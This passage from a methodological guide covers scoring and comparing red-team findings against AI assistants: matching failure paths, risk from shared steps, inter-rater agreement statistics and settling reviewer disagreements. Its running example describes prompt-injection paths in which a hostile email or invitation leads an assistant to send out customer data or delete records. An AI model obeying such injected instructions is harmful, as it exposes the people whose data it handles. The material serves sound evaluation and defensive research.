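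A common way to remove duplicates is to compare each item only with those already kept, but the result then depends on the order of the list. *PSG-Agent* (2025), which builds safety filters for AI agents, uses this method on its data. Applied to the three paths at a threshold of 0.4, it would leave one finding if A came first, because B and C both match A, and two if B or C came first. If a red-team model's findings were always listed before the experts', the experts' versions of matching findings would be discarded. *PSG-Agent* uses much higher thresholds, 0.80 and 0.92 on two parts of each item, so it is rarer for one item to match two others that don't match each other. For failure paths, it is safer to require a match with every member of a group and have a person check any path that could belong to more than one group.

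Organisers can also give some steps more weight. The score is then the total weight of the shared steps divided by the total weight of all the steps in either path.

| Weights | A and B | A and C | B and C | Matches at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step counts 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.17 | A with B, A with C |
| "Obey" counts 4, others 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.44 | All three pairs |
| "Send" and "delete" count 3, others 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.10 | A with B only |

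Weighting "obey" heavily has the same effect as matching findings by the safeguard that failed, and weighting the last step heavily has the same effect as matching them by outcome. Zhou and colleagues chose weights of this kind when they trained their red-team model to rewrite test cases without changing their purpose. The model received 0.2 for keeping the type of risk, 0.2 for keeping the sequence of tool calls and 0.4 for keeping both the harmful outcome and the intent. An engineer repairing the route might reverse those priorities. As with the matching rule, organisers should set the weights before they see the lists.

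### Crediting each finding once

Suppose a red-team model reports findings M1 and M2, an expert reports E1 and E2, and their paths have these overlap scores:

| | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| M2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If each of the model's findings counted at its best score, the total would be 1.1, with 0.6 for M1 and 0.5 for M2. Both scores would come from E1, so the model would receive credit twice for one of the expert's findings and none for the other.

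A one-to-one assignment prevents this by letting each finding belong to only one pair. Pairing M1 with E2 and M2 with E1 gives a total of 1.0, whereas taking the best single pair first, M1 with E1, leaves M2 with E2 and gives a total of 0.7. With ten findings on each side there are more than three million possible assignments, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds one with the highest total without trying them all.

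*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes et al., 2026) uses this algorithm to evaluate AI agents that search for security holes. A language model first compares each of the agent's findings with a reference list and marks every entry the finding might match. One finding can have several candidates, because reports are often too vague to identify a single entry. The algorithm then chooses as many one-to-one pairs as possible, so an agent that reports the same hole five times gets credit for it once. In the example above, with 0.4 as the minimum for a match, this method would produce two matches, while taking the best pair first would produce one.

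Maximising the total score can produce a less believable matching. Suppose M1 and E1 were identical, with a score of 1.0, while M1–E2 and M2–E1 scored 0.55 each and M2–E2 scored 0. The algorithm would split the identical pair, because two scores of 0.55 add up to more than 1.0. Organisers can avoid this by locking in the pairs that both matchers have judged to be the same, then running the algorithm on the rest. They should also exclude pairs below the threshold so that slight resemblances between leftover findings don't add to the score.

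#### One broad finding and several narrow ones

One-to-one assignment works badly when assessors describe failures at different levels of generality. If an expert reports that "the assistant obeys instructions in anything it reads" and the red-team model reports the specific failure paths A, B and C, the expert's finding can pair with only one of them. The other two will look like discoveries the expert missed.

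Conde and colleagues describe the same difficulty in writing a reference list. If an entry is too general, nobody can tell whether a finding matches the vulnerability itself or only its broad class. But if it is too specific, the judge may reject a valid finding because the agent reached the vulnerability by another route. They recommend that experts periodically review entries that keep matching several findings and rewrite them if necessary.

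A broad finding should match several narrow ones when its report contains enough evidence to reproduce each of them. If the expert tested an email, an invitation and a deletion request and attached the logs, the matcher can split the report into three findings and pair each with one narrow finding. If the expert tested only an email that exposed customer data, the report supports only A, even if its title is more general.

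If the goal is to count repairs, the matcher can instead group the narrow reports that share a fix and pair the group with the broad finding. Either method brings both lists to the same level of detail before anyone assigns credit. If the matcher lacks the evidence to split a broad report, that report can still receive partial credit through its containment score, but the study should show that credit separately from full matches.

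### How shared steps affect risk

Developers may also want to know the chance that at least one reported attack will succeed. Suppose a hostile email has a 0.5 chance of reaching the assistant and, independently, a hostile invitation has a 0.5 chance. The steps that paths A and B share, from obeying to sending, work with probability 0.2, so each path has a 0.1 chance of success.

The shared steps either work for both paths or for neither. The chance that they work is 0.2, and the chance that at least one hostile item arrives is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, so the chance that at least one path succeeds is 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15. If the paths were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that the formula for independent cut sets is correct only if no component appears in more than one of them. Otherwise, analysts have to subtract the cases they have counted twice. Adding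 0.1 for each path and subtracting 0.05, the chance that both succeed, also gives 0.15.

The error grows with the number of paths. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each give a 0.65 chance of failure. If ten attack paths instead had different starting points but shared their remaining steps, as A and B do, the chance would be only about 0.20. When a red-team model reports ten entry points to the same weakness, they therefore represent much less risk than ten independent findings would.

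The correct figure depends on what the 0.2 means. If it expresses doubt about whether this version of the assistant can be tricked at all, the answer is the same for both paths and 0.15 is correct. If it means that the assistant obeys one in five hostile messages at random, each attempt succeeds or fails independently and 0.19 is correct, even though the steps look the same on paper. Repeated tests can help distinguish these cases.

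Shared steps make it less likely that at least one attack succeeds, but more likely that both do. The chance that both A and B succeed is 0.05, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. Wrongly assuming independence can also make a pair of safeguards look too strong. Two filters that each fail 10% of the time would fail together 1% of the time if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they rely on the same language model and always fail on the same messages. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that software can't find such common causes from the fault tree alone, so experts have to look for them.

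Overlap also affects how much a repair reduces risk. Blocking all hostile emails would reduce the risk from A and B from 0.15 to 0.10. Someone who thought the paths were independent would expect a larger drop, from 0.19 to 0.10. Stopping any one shared step would remove the risk from both paths. An overlap score of 0.60 doesn't show which steps the paths share, so the matcher needs to record those steps too.

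### Strict, graded and decisive-step scoring

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a pair of findings either matches or earns no credit. The result is easy to explain, and it suits cases where every step matters, since an attack with a missing step may not work. But it can deny credit to a nearly complete account. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested how well eight language models could reconstruct a known attack from a network's records. The models found between 46% and 96% of the attack's steps, and every step they reported was real. All-or-nothing scoring would have given the two best models, which each missed one step, the same mark as the model that missed more than half.

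Graded scoring gives credit for each step, but the score depends on how finely the reference list divides the attack. Most of the difference between those eight models came from five minutes of activity that the list split into 11 steps. The best models listed all 11, while OpenAI's GPT models reported between two and five. A coarser list would have made the gap smaller. An assessor can also earn credit for several easy steps while missing the one that made the attack possible.

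Decisive-step scoring gives credit only for identifying the step judged decisive. For path A, this might be the assistant's failure to distinguish its owner's instructions from text in an email. Developers may care most about this step because identifying it shows them what to repair. Choosing the step is difficult because every condition in a minimal set is necessary, so the logic of the attack does not make one more decisive than another. The team that controls outgoing messages may choose a different step from the team that trains the model.

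Studies should report a strict and a lenient result together. In the example with M1, M2, E1 and E2, the choice of scoring can produce complete agreement or none:

| Scoring | Shared credit | Agreement between the two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: only identical paths match | 0 | 0/4 = 0% |
| Graded: best one-to-one total | 1.0 | 1.0/3.0 = 33% |
| Lenient: pairs of at least 0.4 match | 2 | 2/2 = 100% |

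The last column divides the shared credit by the number of findings (four) minus that credit, so a full match counts as one finding instead of two. A reader who saw only the 100% or only the 0% would not know that the lists had something in common but no identical paths.

Zhou and colleagues give strict and lenient figures for a similar comparison, between the tool calls their system predicted and those an agent made when an attack succeeded. The agent carried out 63.5% of the predicted sequences in full. Among "the remaining 39.6%", according to the paper, it made at least 80% of the predicted calls in 71.5% of cases and at least 60% in 93.0%. 63.5% and 39.6% add up to 103.1%, so at least one is wrong. Whichever one is corrected, the agent made at least 80% of the predicted calls in about 89% to 90% of all sequences, and at least 60% in about 97%.

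There may be a further problem. An agent can complete 80% of a sequence without finishing it only if the sequence has at least five calls, but two examples in the paper have only two and three. The 71.5% and 93.0% figures would make more sense as shares of all the sequences, including those carried out in full. Until Zhou and colleagues correct the passage, the result at the 80% level could be anywhere from about 72% to 90%. The strict figure is less uncertain, at 60% to 64%.

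## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Before any discussion, the organisers can measure how often reviewers independently reached the same answer. No single statistic suits every kind of answer. A validity verdict is a yes or a no. Severity ratings have an order, so "low" and "critical" for the same finding is a worse disagreement than "high" and "critical". Matchers judge whether two findings are the same, and in nearly all pairs they are different.

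| Judgement | Kind of answer | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding valid? | Yes or no | Cohen's kappa for two reviewers, Fleiss's kappa for more, each with positive and negative agreement |
| How severe is it? | Ordered levels | Weighted kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha with ordered distances |
| How likely is it? | A number | Intraclass correlation |
| What category is it in? | One label | Kappa or alpha |
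| What categories is it in? | Several labels | Alpha with a distance between sets |
| Are two findings the same? | Same or different, for each pair | Positive agreement and kappa |
| Which failures did each assessor find? | Lists from a free search | Positive agreement, or any-two agreement |

### Correcting for chance

Two reviewers who accept or reject findings by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

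κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of findings on which the reviewers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had assigned verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Let *a* be the number of findings both reviewers accept, *b* the number only the first accepts, *c* the number only the second accepts, and *d* the number both reject. With *n* findings in all, *p*ₒ = (*a* + *d*)/*n* and *p*ₑ = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)]/*n*².

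Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. *p*ₒ becomes the average share of reviewer pairs that agree on a finding, and *p*ₑ comes from the pooled rates of all the reviewers.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between reviewers of the same finding, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two answers drawn from the whole study. Alpha can still be calculated when some answers are missing. The organisers choose how to measure the size of a disagreement, so alpha works for ordered levels and sets of labels as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

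Alpha and Fleiss's kappa are almost equal when every reviewer judges every finding and the answers have no order, so comparing them is a useful check on the arithmetic. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o check 30 websites for ten kinds of usability fault, three times each. For whether a fault was present, they report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.500 but an alpha of −0.0002. They deny that this is a calculation error and attribute it to alpha being conservative with unbalanced data. But with about 900 answers the two statistics should differ by less than 0.001, so alpha should also have been about 0.50. The software may have treated the three sessions as the items and the 300 judgements in each as the raters, which would produce a value this close to zero, but this is a guess.

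### When reviewers accept nearly everything

Two pairs of reviewers might each agree on 90 of 100 findings, with the first pair accepting about half of the findings and the second accepting most of them. The last row of the table shows two reviewers who each accept 90% of findings at random, without reading them.

| Both accept, split, split, both reject | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
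|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 5, 5, 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 81, 9, 9, 1 (random verdicts) | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Kappa is lower for the second pair because two reviewers who each accept 90% of findings would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). They agreed on 90%, which is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their kappa is 0.44. Chance agreement for the first pair is 50%, so their 90% agreement is 40 points above chance out of a possible 50, and their kappa is 0.80.

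Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement in lopsided data. In Gwet's model, reviewers guess on some findings and judge the rest correctly, so agreement is due to chance only where at least one of them guessed. Guesses would split evenly between "valid" and "invalid", so if nearly all the verdicts are "valid", the reviewers probably guessed rarely. The alternative coefficient, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but sets

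*p*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the average share of findings that the two reviewers accept. For the second pair, *p* is 0.9 and *p*ₑ is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.88. With *K* categories, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, *p*ₑ is the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) over all the categories, divided by *K* − 1.

Gwet also shows that kappa can change even if the reviewers' accuracy doesn't. Suppose each reviewer is right with probability *s* on valid and invalid findings alike, their errors are independent, and a share *v* of the findings is valid. Then

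κ = (2*s* − 1)²*v*(1 − *v*) / [(2*s* − 1)²*v*(1 − *v*) + *s*(1 − *s*)]

Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of findings, regardless of how many findings are valid. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the findings are valid and 0.45 if 95% are. So if 95% of the human experts' findings and half of the red-team model's were valid, the same reviewers would have a much lower kappa on the experts' findings. Someone comparing the two kappas might wrongly conclude that the experts had written less clearly.

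AC1 has the opposite weakness. It gives the random reviewers in the last row 0.78, because its estimate of how often reviewers guess is low when they accept nearly everything. Gwet's own example has a similar problem. Two raters judge 125 cases, agreeing on 118 positives and no negatives and splitting on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94%, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this paradoxical because the raters ought to count as reliable, and AC1 would be 0.94. But if they were reviewing red-team findings, they would have disagreed about every finding that either of them rejected, so an organiser would have no evidence that they could recognise a false report.

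Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, tested eleven coefficients on more than a million possible two-by-two tables and ranked AC1 among the best. But their benchmark was the coefficient *G*, which for two categories equals twice the raw agreement minus one. So a statistic that stays close to raw agreement will do well in this test, whether or not the reviewers can tell good findings from bad.

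Positive and negative agreement measure separately how well reviewers agree on accepting and on rejecting findings. Positive agreement is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), and negative agreement is 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*). In the second row, the reviewers nearly always agree about which findings to accept, but when one rejects a finding, the other does so only half the time. *Appendix F* of the guide to GATE, a text-analysis toolkit, recommends reporting both figures alongside kappa to show this kind of difference.

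Printing the four cells is better still, because readers can then calculate any coefficient and check the ones in the paper. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared a person's labels with a language model's on what it describes as 80 held-out software problem reports. For whether a report concerned usability, it gives an AC1 of 0.957 and a kappa of 0.856. Its precision (98.08%), recall (98.08%) and specificity (87.5%) fit cells of 51, 1, 1 and 7, which reproduce both coefficients exactly but add up to only 60. Twenty of the 80 reports therefore seem to be missing from the calculation, and the person labelled only eight of the other 60 as unrelated to usability.

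### Severity and likelihood

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa penalises larger ones more:

κ_w = 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ / Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of findings that one reviewer put at level *i* and the other at level *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty, which is zero when the levels are the same.

Suppose two pairs of reviewers each rate 100 findings, and every reviewer rates 33 of them low, 35 medium and 32 high.

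| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 70 | 70 |
| One level apart | 30 | 16 |
| Two levels apart | 0 | 14 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa, penalties 1 and 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa, penalties 1 and 4 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Only the weighted versions distinguish a pair of reviewers that never confuses low with high from one that does so 14 times. Their values also depend on the penalties, so the organisers should choose these before the review and publish them. In Platt and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated severity on a five-level scale. Two sessions gave the same rating only about 56% of the time, but weighted kappa was between 0.60 and 0.67 because many of the differences were small.

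When reviewers give numerical estimates, such as the chance that an email attack like path A will work, organisers can measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between findings. Suppose 60% of the variation comes from these differences, 20% from some reviewers giving consistently higher estimates than others, and 20% from everything else. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is then 0.60. If only the ranking of findings matters, organisers can leave out the variation from consistently high or low reviewers, which gives 60/80, or 0.75. The average of three reviewers' estimates is more reliable than one reviewer's estimate, with an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement of 60/(60 + 40/3), or 0.82.

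### Findings with several labels

If one reviewer labels a finding as both a data leak and a prompt injection and the other labels it only as a prompt injection, treating their answers as completely different would overstate their disagreement. A simple distance between two sets of labels is 1 minus their Jaccard score, which gives 0.5 here. Alpha can use this distance to calculate both *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ.

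| Finding | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leak, injection | injection | 0.5 |
| 2 | leak, injection | leak, injection | 0 |
| 3 | deletion, injection | deletion, injection | 0 |
| 4 | leak | leak | 0 |

*D*ₒ is the mean of the last column, 0.125. The eight sets of labels form 28 pairs, whose average distance is 0.554, so alpha is 1 − 0.125/0.554, or 0.77. Counting any difference as total disagreement would lower alpha to 0.70. A real study would need far more than four findings.

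Studies sometimes compare reviewers' labels one at a time, which can make agreement look much higher than comparing whole sets of labels. Suppose two reviewers each assign two of 11 categories to a finding and have only one in common. They agree on 9 of the 11 categories, or 82%, mostly because both left the same eight blank, but the Jaccard score of their two sets is only 0.33. Something like this may explain why Kalu and colleagues report 62.5% agreement on their 11 usability themes but an AC1 of 0.91. The 62.5% probably comes from comparing all the themes assigned to a report at once, and the 0.91 probably comes from comparing them one at a time.

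### When nobody can count what both assessors missed

A free search leaves *d* unknown, so kappa has no definite value. MeasuringU gives a real example from usability testing. Two evaluators watched the same recordings and listed 14 and 17 problems, of which 10 were the same. So *a* is 10, *b* and *c* are 7 and 4, and the table of reported problems has nothing to put in *d*. The value of kappa depends on what the analyst assumes:

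| Assumed *d* | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 |
| 20 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 |

With *d* at zero, kappa is negative, which suggests that the evaluators agreed less than expected by chance, although they shared most of their findings. Positive agreement doesn't use *d*. For these two lists it is (2 × 20)/(2 × 20 + 7 + 4), or 0.78, and kappa approaches that figure as *d* grows.

Hripcsak and Rothschild proved this relation. They also proved that positive agreement equals the F1 score, which information-retrieval researchers use to compare a system's answers with a list of correct ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds. Its formula is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). If the 14-item list is the reference, the other evaluator has a precision of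 10/17 and a recall of 10/14. The F1 score is then 0.65, the same as positive agreement, and swapping the two lists would not change it. With several experts, the average F1 score over all pairs equals their average positive agreement. An organiser can therefore measure agreement between experts even if none of their lists can be treated as correct.

Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, shows how slowly kappa can approach its limit, positive agreement, as the number of cases both reviewers mark negative (*d*) grows. With 227 cases that both mark positive (*a*) and 81 disagreements, positive agreement is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 when *d* is 192 and almost 0.849 when *d* is about 40,000.

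Positive agreement is always at least as high as any-two agreement for the same pair of lists, because it counts shared findings twice. If any-two agreement is *J*, positive agreement is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so MeasuringU's 48% corresponds to 65%. A study that switches from any-two to positive agreement will therefore seem to have found more overlap. Positive agreement also isn't corrected for chance. This matters little when reviewers search a huge space, because two people rarely describe the same failure by luck, but it matters a great deal when they work from a short fixed list, as the random reviewers' 0.90 showed.

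When reviewers match findings, the negative cases can be counted, but they far outnumber the positive ones. Suppose two matchers review all 2,415 pairs among 70 findings, and each marks 18 pairs as duplicates, 12 of them in common. They agree on 99.5% of all pairs, and AC1 is also 0.995, because both left nearly every pair unmarked. Positive agreement is 0.67 and kappa is 0.66. These lower figures are more useful because they reflect the matchers' disagreement about duplicates, where each left unmarked a third of the pairs the other had marked.

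### Agreement in red-teaming studies

Early red teams often hired crowdworkers to attack a model, as in *Red teaming language models to reduce harms* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers and translators can be a poor choice for testing models for disinformation, because how much harm a false story can do depends on local politics. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) built attacks from false claims that fact-checkers had recorded in the United States and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi. GPT-4o judged the models' responses.

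To check that judge, the researchers sampled 200 responses, 100 for each country. Four of the paper's authors scored them, two per country, chosen for their language skills and knowledge of the country. They discussed the task first, then independently scored the responses from 1 to 5 using the judge's criteria. A score of 3 meant neutral or unobjectionable, and 4 or more counted as a successful attack.

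Fleiss's kappa for the two coders and GPT-4o was 0.962 for the American sample and 0.650 for the Indian one. One Indian coder agreed perfectly with GPT-4o, but the other was much more reluctant to call a response harmful. When the researchers also counted scores of 3 as successes, kappa for the Indian sample rose to 0.985, so the strict coder had apparently given 3 to many responses that the others scored 4 or 5. The gap between the countries might have disappeared with a different second coder, so it is weak evidence that disinformation in India is harder to judge.

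A three-way kappa doesn't show whether one rater disagrees with the other two. For example, kappa would be about 0.65 if two raters counted the same 78 of 100 responses as successes and a third accepted only 56 of those 78. The pairwise kappas would be 1.00, 0.53 and 0.53, which would show that the third rater was the one who differed. Red-team organisers can publish these pairwise figures without collecting more ratings.

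The direction of the disagreements also helps to explain them. In all 22 disagreements in this example, the strict rater rejects a response that the others accept, which suggests that this rater has a higher threshold for acceptance. If the disagreements had been split evenly, with 11 in each direction, carelessness or an ambiguous criterion would be more likely.

Silveira and Siqueira describe a largely forgotten suggestion by Cohen for measuring this, which is to divide kappa by the highest value it could reach given how often each rater says yes. For the strict rater, the highest possible kappa is also 0.53, so the ratio is 1 and the whole shortfall comes from the different thresholds. They reject the correction because it appears to exaggerate agreement in their tests. But for their first three test tables, they list the maximum kappa itself, not kappa divided by it. For cells of 90,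 10, 10 and 90, they give 1.00 where the corrected figure should be 0.80.

### Confidence intervals and sample size

A kappa from 100 findings can be very imprecise. In the first pair of reviewers, with cells 45, 5, 5 and 45, the approximate 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For the second, with cells 85, 5, 5 and 5, it runs from 0.16 to 0.73. The second interval is wider because each reviewer rejected only ten findings, so a few different verdicts would change kappa a lot. Halving the interval's width would take about 400 findings with the same mix of verdicts.

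Some common formulas for these intervals are wrong for the purpose. In a MeasuringU example with 50 yes-or-no ratings, kappa is 0.58 and the interval is given as 0.31 to 0.86. That interval is too wide because it uses a standard error designed for testing whether kappa is zero. The formula designed for intervals gives 0.35 to 0.81. In MeasuringU's second example, where two researchers agreed on 50 of 52 comments but only 3 of those were positive, the same mistake makes the interval too narrow. MeasuringU gives 0.47 to 0.99, but the interval should start at about 0.38. *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* warns that widely used software such as SPSS makes a similar mistake with three or more raters.

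Bootstrapping is a simple alternative. The analyst draws findings at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, recalculates kappa, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Whenever a finding is drawn, all the reviewers' verdicts on it should be included. If ten findings are variations on one attack, the analyst should draw them as a group, because they aren't ten independent tests of the reviewers. Bootstrapping can still fail if the original set is small and so few findings were rejected that some samples contain none.

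These methods treat the reviewers as fixed and only the findings as a sample. Gwet's *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) points out that the choice of raters adds uncertainty, which the usual estimators leave out. In Cuevas and colleagues' Indian result, for example, the interval around 0.65 would narrow if the same two coders scored a thousand more responses, but the researchers would need more coders to learn how well another pair would agree.

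Organisers can choose a sample size by deciding what level of agreement they want to rule out. In radiology, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* set its required sample at 59 to give a 90% chance of detecting agreement better than a kappa of 0.50. That number depends on the expected true kappa and the balance of verdicts, so it does not transfer to a red-team study where reviewers will accept nine findings in ten. If most findings are valid, adding known invalid ones makes it easier to measure how well reviewers reject invalid findings. The organisers would then have to report kappa for the enriched set separately, because changing the mix changes kappa.

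### Labels such as "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa in words, usually with a scale by Landis and Koch on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged their boundaries were arbitrary but thought the scale useful as a guide. Silveira and Siqueira compare it with scales by Altman and Fleiss. A kappa of 0.30 is "fair" on the Landis and Koch and Altman scales but "poor" on Fleiss's, and 0.78 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's, "good" on Altman's and "excellent" on Fleiss's. Cuevas and colleagues call their 0.650 "moderate", though it would be "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

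Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" are even less reliable when authors apply them to different coefficients. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* found a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same psychiatric diagnoses, so agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the Landis and Koch scale for AC1.

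These scales don't account for the consequences of a wrong verdict. A kappa of 0.65 may be good enough for a rough count of harmful responses, but it would be worrying if a company planned to dismiss every security report that a single reviewer rejected.

### Shared errors and different standards

Reviewers who agree can all be wrong. Pairs of GPT-4o sessions gave the same answer about whether a usability fault was present in 82% to 85% of comparisons, but Platt and colleagues caution that this shows only internal consistency. The Indian coder who agreed perfectly with GPT-4o used the same scoring criteria, so they may both have applied the criteria correctly or both have read them too broadly. Planting items with known answers would help to distinguish these possibilities.

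Low agreement can also be informative. The strict coder may have had a good reason for the lower scores, perhaps that familiar political exaggeration seemed less likely to mislead readers in India. Cuevas and colleagues concluded that the judge was reliable because the other three coders agreed closely with it. That is reasonable if the strict coder misread the instructions. But if that coder noticed something about the local audience that the others missed, the measured success rates for India are too high. Training the strict coder to score like the others would have raised kappa in either case.

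## Settling disagreements

A study that counts findings needs a verdict on each one, even when one reviewer accepts it and another rejects it. How the organisers should reach that verdict depends on why the reviewers disagree. A reviewer who overlooked a line in the log only needs to see it, but rereading the log won't settle a disagreement about how much harm is acceptable.

### Finding the cause

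The table uses path A, in which a hostile email makes the company's assistant send out customer data.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One reviewer overlooks the log entry for the outgoing message. | Point to the entry and let the reviewer correct the verdict. |
| Missing evidence | The log ends before the assistant sends anything. | Ask the assessor for the rest of the log, or repeat the attack. |
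| Missing expertise | One reviewer can't tell real customer records from invented ones. | Ask someone who knows the database. |
| Unclear criterion | The assistant sent encrypted records, and the criterion doesn't mention encryption. | Have the organisers decide, then apply the decision to every finding. |
| Difference of values | Both agree that one customer's first name leaked, but only one thinks this harmful enough to count. | Record both views, and let whoever is responsible for the system set the minimum harm. |

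None of these disagreements should go straight to a vote. Two reviewers who missed a log entry would outvote the one who read it, and two generalists would outvote the database administrator. When evidence is missing, a vote doesn't supply it. If the criterion is unclear, reviewers could vote one way on encrypted records on Monday and the other way on Tuesday. Reviewers who disagree about values can choose a policy by vote, but the result doesn't show that the minority made a mistake. Voting works best for close estimates, such as whether a severity is medium or high, when qualified reviewers have the same evidence and understand the scale the same way.

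To find the cause of a disagreement, the coordinator can ask each reviewer which log entry and which part of the criterion decided their verdict. The causes can vary within a single study. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a program that looks for faults in the written reasoning of language models. Four researchers checked the steps it flagged, and the team traced the 12 cases in which the first researcher rejected the program's verdict. Three came from the program mislabelling a step, three came from that researcher's reading of a definition, and six depended on what the model was doing in the passage, such as whether it was still finishing a line of thought. The researchers could also answer "undecided", and for 11 further items they couldn't tell from the text whether the fault was there.

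*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, resolved disagreements according to their cause. Of its 1,500 questions, 57 passed one check but seemed at the next to test the wrong risk. A senior researcher removed the 21 that were faulty and kept but flagged the 36 that fitted more than one category. A simple vote to keep or remove each question would not have distinguished between these two problems.

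Some disagreements are also worth recording for the next study. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for people who label Chinese court decisions, recommends settling routine disagreements through discussion and referring conceptual ones to the project lead or an expert. It also recommends recording the conceptual ones in a file of difficult issues. Red-team organisers could use such a file to improve the criterion before their next exercise.

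### Discussion, third reviewers and votes

Discussion takes the least effort of the procedures and corrects careless mistakes quickly. The reviewers lock their first verdicts, read each other's reasons and talk until they agree. They then record the new verdict and what changed it. If a reviewer changes their verdict without naming any evidence or rule, the coordinator should treat the finding as unresolved, because the reviewer may simply have deferred to a more senior or persistent colleague.

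Reviewers' first verdicts have to stay on record after the reviewers discuss them. In their review of red-teaming papers, Wan and colleagues had one author code each paper and then checked the codes together, so they could not report how well independent coders would have agreed.

If discussion fails, or the organisers want to avoid it, a third reviewer can decide and should be free to reject both answers. *Peerify* (2026) had two language models label claims from peer reviews and sent their disagreements to a human. The human chose one model's label in about 49% of cases, chose the other's in about 41%, and judged both wrong in about 10%. In red teaming, one reviewer might accept path A as a data leak while another rejects it because a filter blocked the message. The right answer could be that the unauthorised database query is a separate valid finding.

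Third reviewers can have more work than the agreement rate suggests. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning by language models, two annotators agreed on at least 95% of their yes-or-no judgements. But a dispute about one step sent the whole response to the adjudicator, and disputes about whether a step was sound affected 595 responses, or 22.9%. If two reviewers have a 95% chance of agreeing on each step of a failure path, independent of the other steps, they will disagree on at least one step in about 19% of four-step paths and 40% of ten-step paths.

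Organisers also need to say exactly which differences go to the third reviewer. In *AgentTriage* (2026), two annotators independently reconstructed 126 AI-agent security cases, and a third resolved the 17.5% with at least one disagreement. The first two agreed completely on the other 82.5%, so their answers should overlap by at least 0.825 on average, even if they had nothing in common in the disputed cases. But the reported average for the links between steps is 0.820. Either *AgentTriage* averaged over all links instead of over cases, or some differences never reached the third annotator.

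A panel of three can vote, but its members may give three different answers. This happened in 152 of the 3,600 cases that *SafeTutors* put to a three-way vote, and the senior researcher decided those. A panel can also contradict itself when the criterion has several parts. The criterion for path A requires that customer data left the company and that no authorised user asked for the transfer:

| | Data left the company | Nobody authorised it | Verdict |
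|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Valid |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | Invalid |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Invalid |

A majority thinks the finding meets each requirement, yet a majority also rejects it. This happens on panels of judges too, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. Here the coordinator should first check the logs, which probably show whether the data left and who asked for it. If part of the criterion still needs a vote, the organisers should decide in advance whether the panel votes on each part or only on the final verdict.

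### Delphi rounds

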